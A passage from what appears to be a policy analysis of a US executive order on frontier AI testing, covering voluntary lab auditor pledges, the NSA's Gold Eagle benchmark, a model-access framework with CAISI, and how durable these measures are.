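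These deadlines closely resemble those that OMB gave agencies in 2024, which also began with an appointment, a board and a plan. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise even if the first audit took two years. The companies have more money and technical staff than most agencies, so they have less excuse for complying only on paper. Better signs of progress will be what the auditors can examine and whether a company ever delays a model because of their findings.

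### The five tests

The order provided few resources and no money, so Gold Eagle started with what agencies already had. The NSA is better placed than most agencies because it already has hacking specialists and an AI Security Center. The number of these specialists working on the benchmark is not public. The planned expansion of cybersecurity hiring could help if some of the recruits test models as well as defend networks.

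The framework's main purpose is access to models, and the largest American developers have at least discussed its terms. But they were already giving CAISI access, so it is hard to know how much the order added. The gain could be large if the NSA's testers now see models earlier, or see versions that CAISI could not examine.

The order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so it was clearly meant to be used repeatedly. But the government has not published any results from it or a count of the models tested. De Mooy proposes annual unclassified statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews, which would be enough to show whether the benchmark is being used repeatedly, without revealing how any test works.

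The June limits are the clearest case so far of the US government delaying or withdrawing a frontier model. They show that the government can impose consequences, an important part of oversight capacity. But no test result is publicly connected to either decision, and the framework that might have linked testing to such decisions came later, so the limits are not evidence that evaluation guided the government.

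Whether the work done under the order would survive its revocation is still untested, since the order remains in force and the president who signed it is still in office. CISA's patching directive is the best protected because it rests on a statute. The NSA could keep using a good benchmark after a revocation. The access framework is more vulnerable because it depends on companies' willingness to cooperate and on an administration that wants to see their models.
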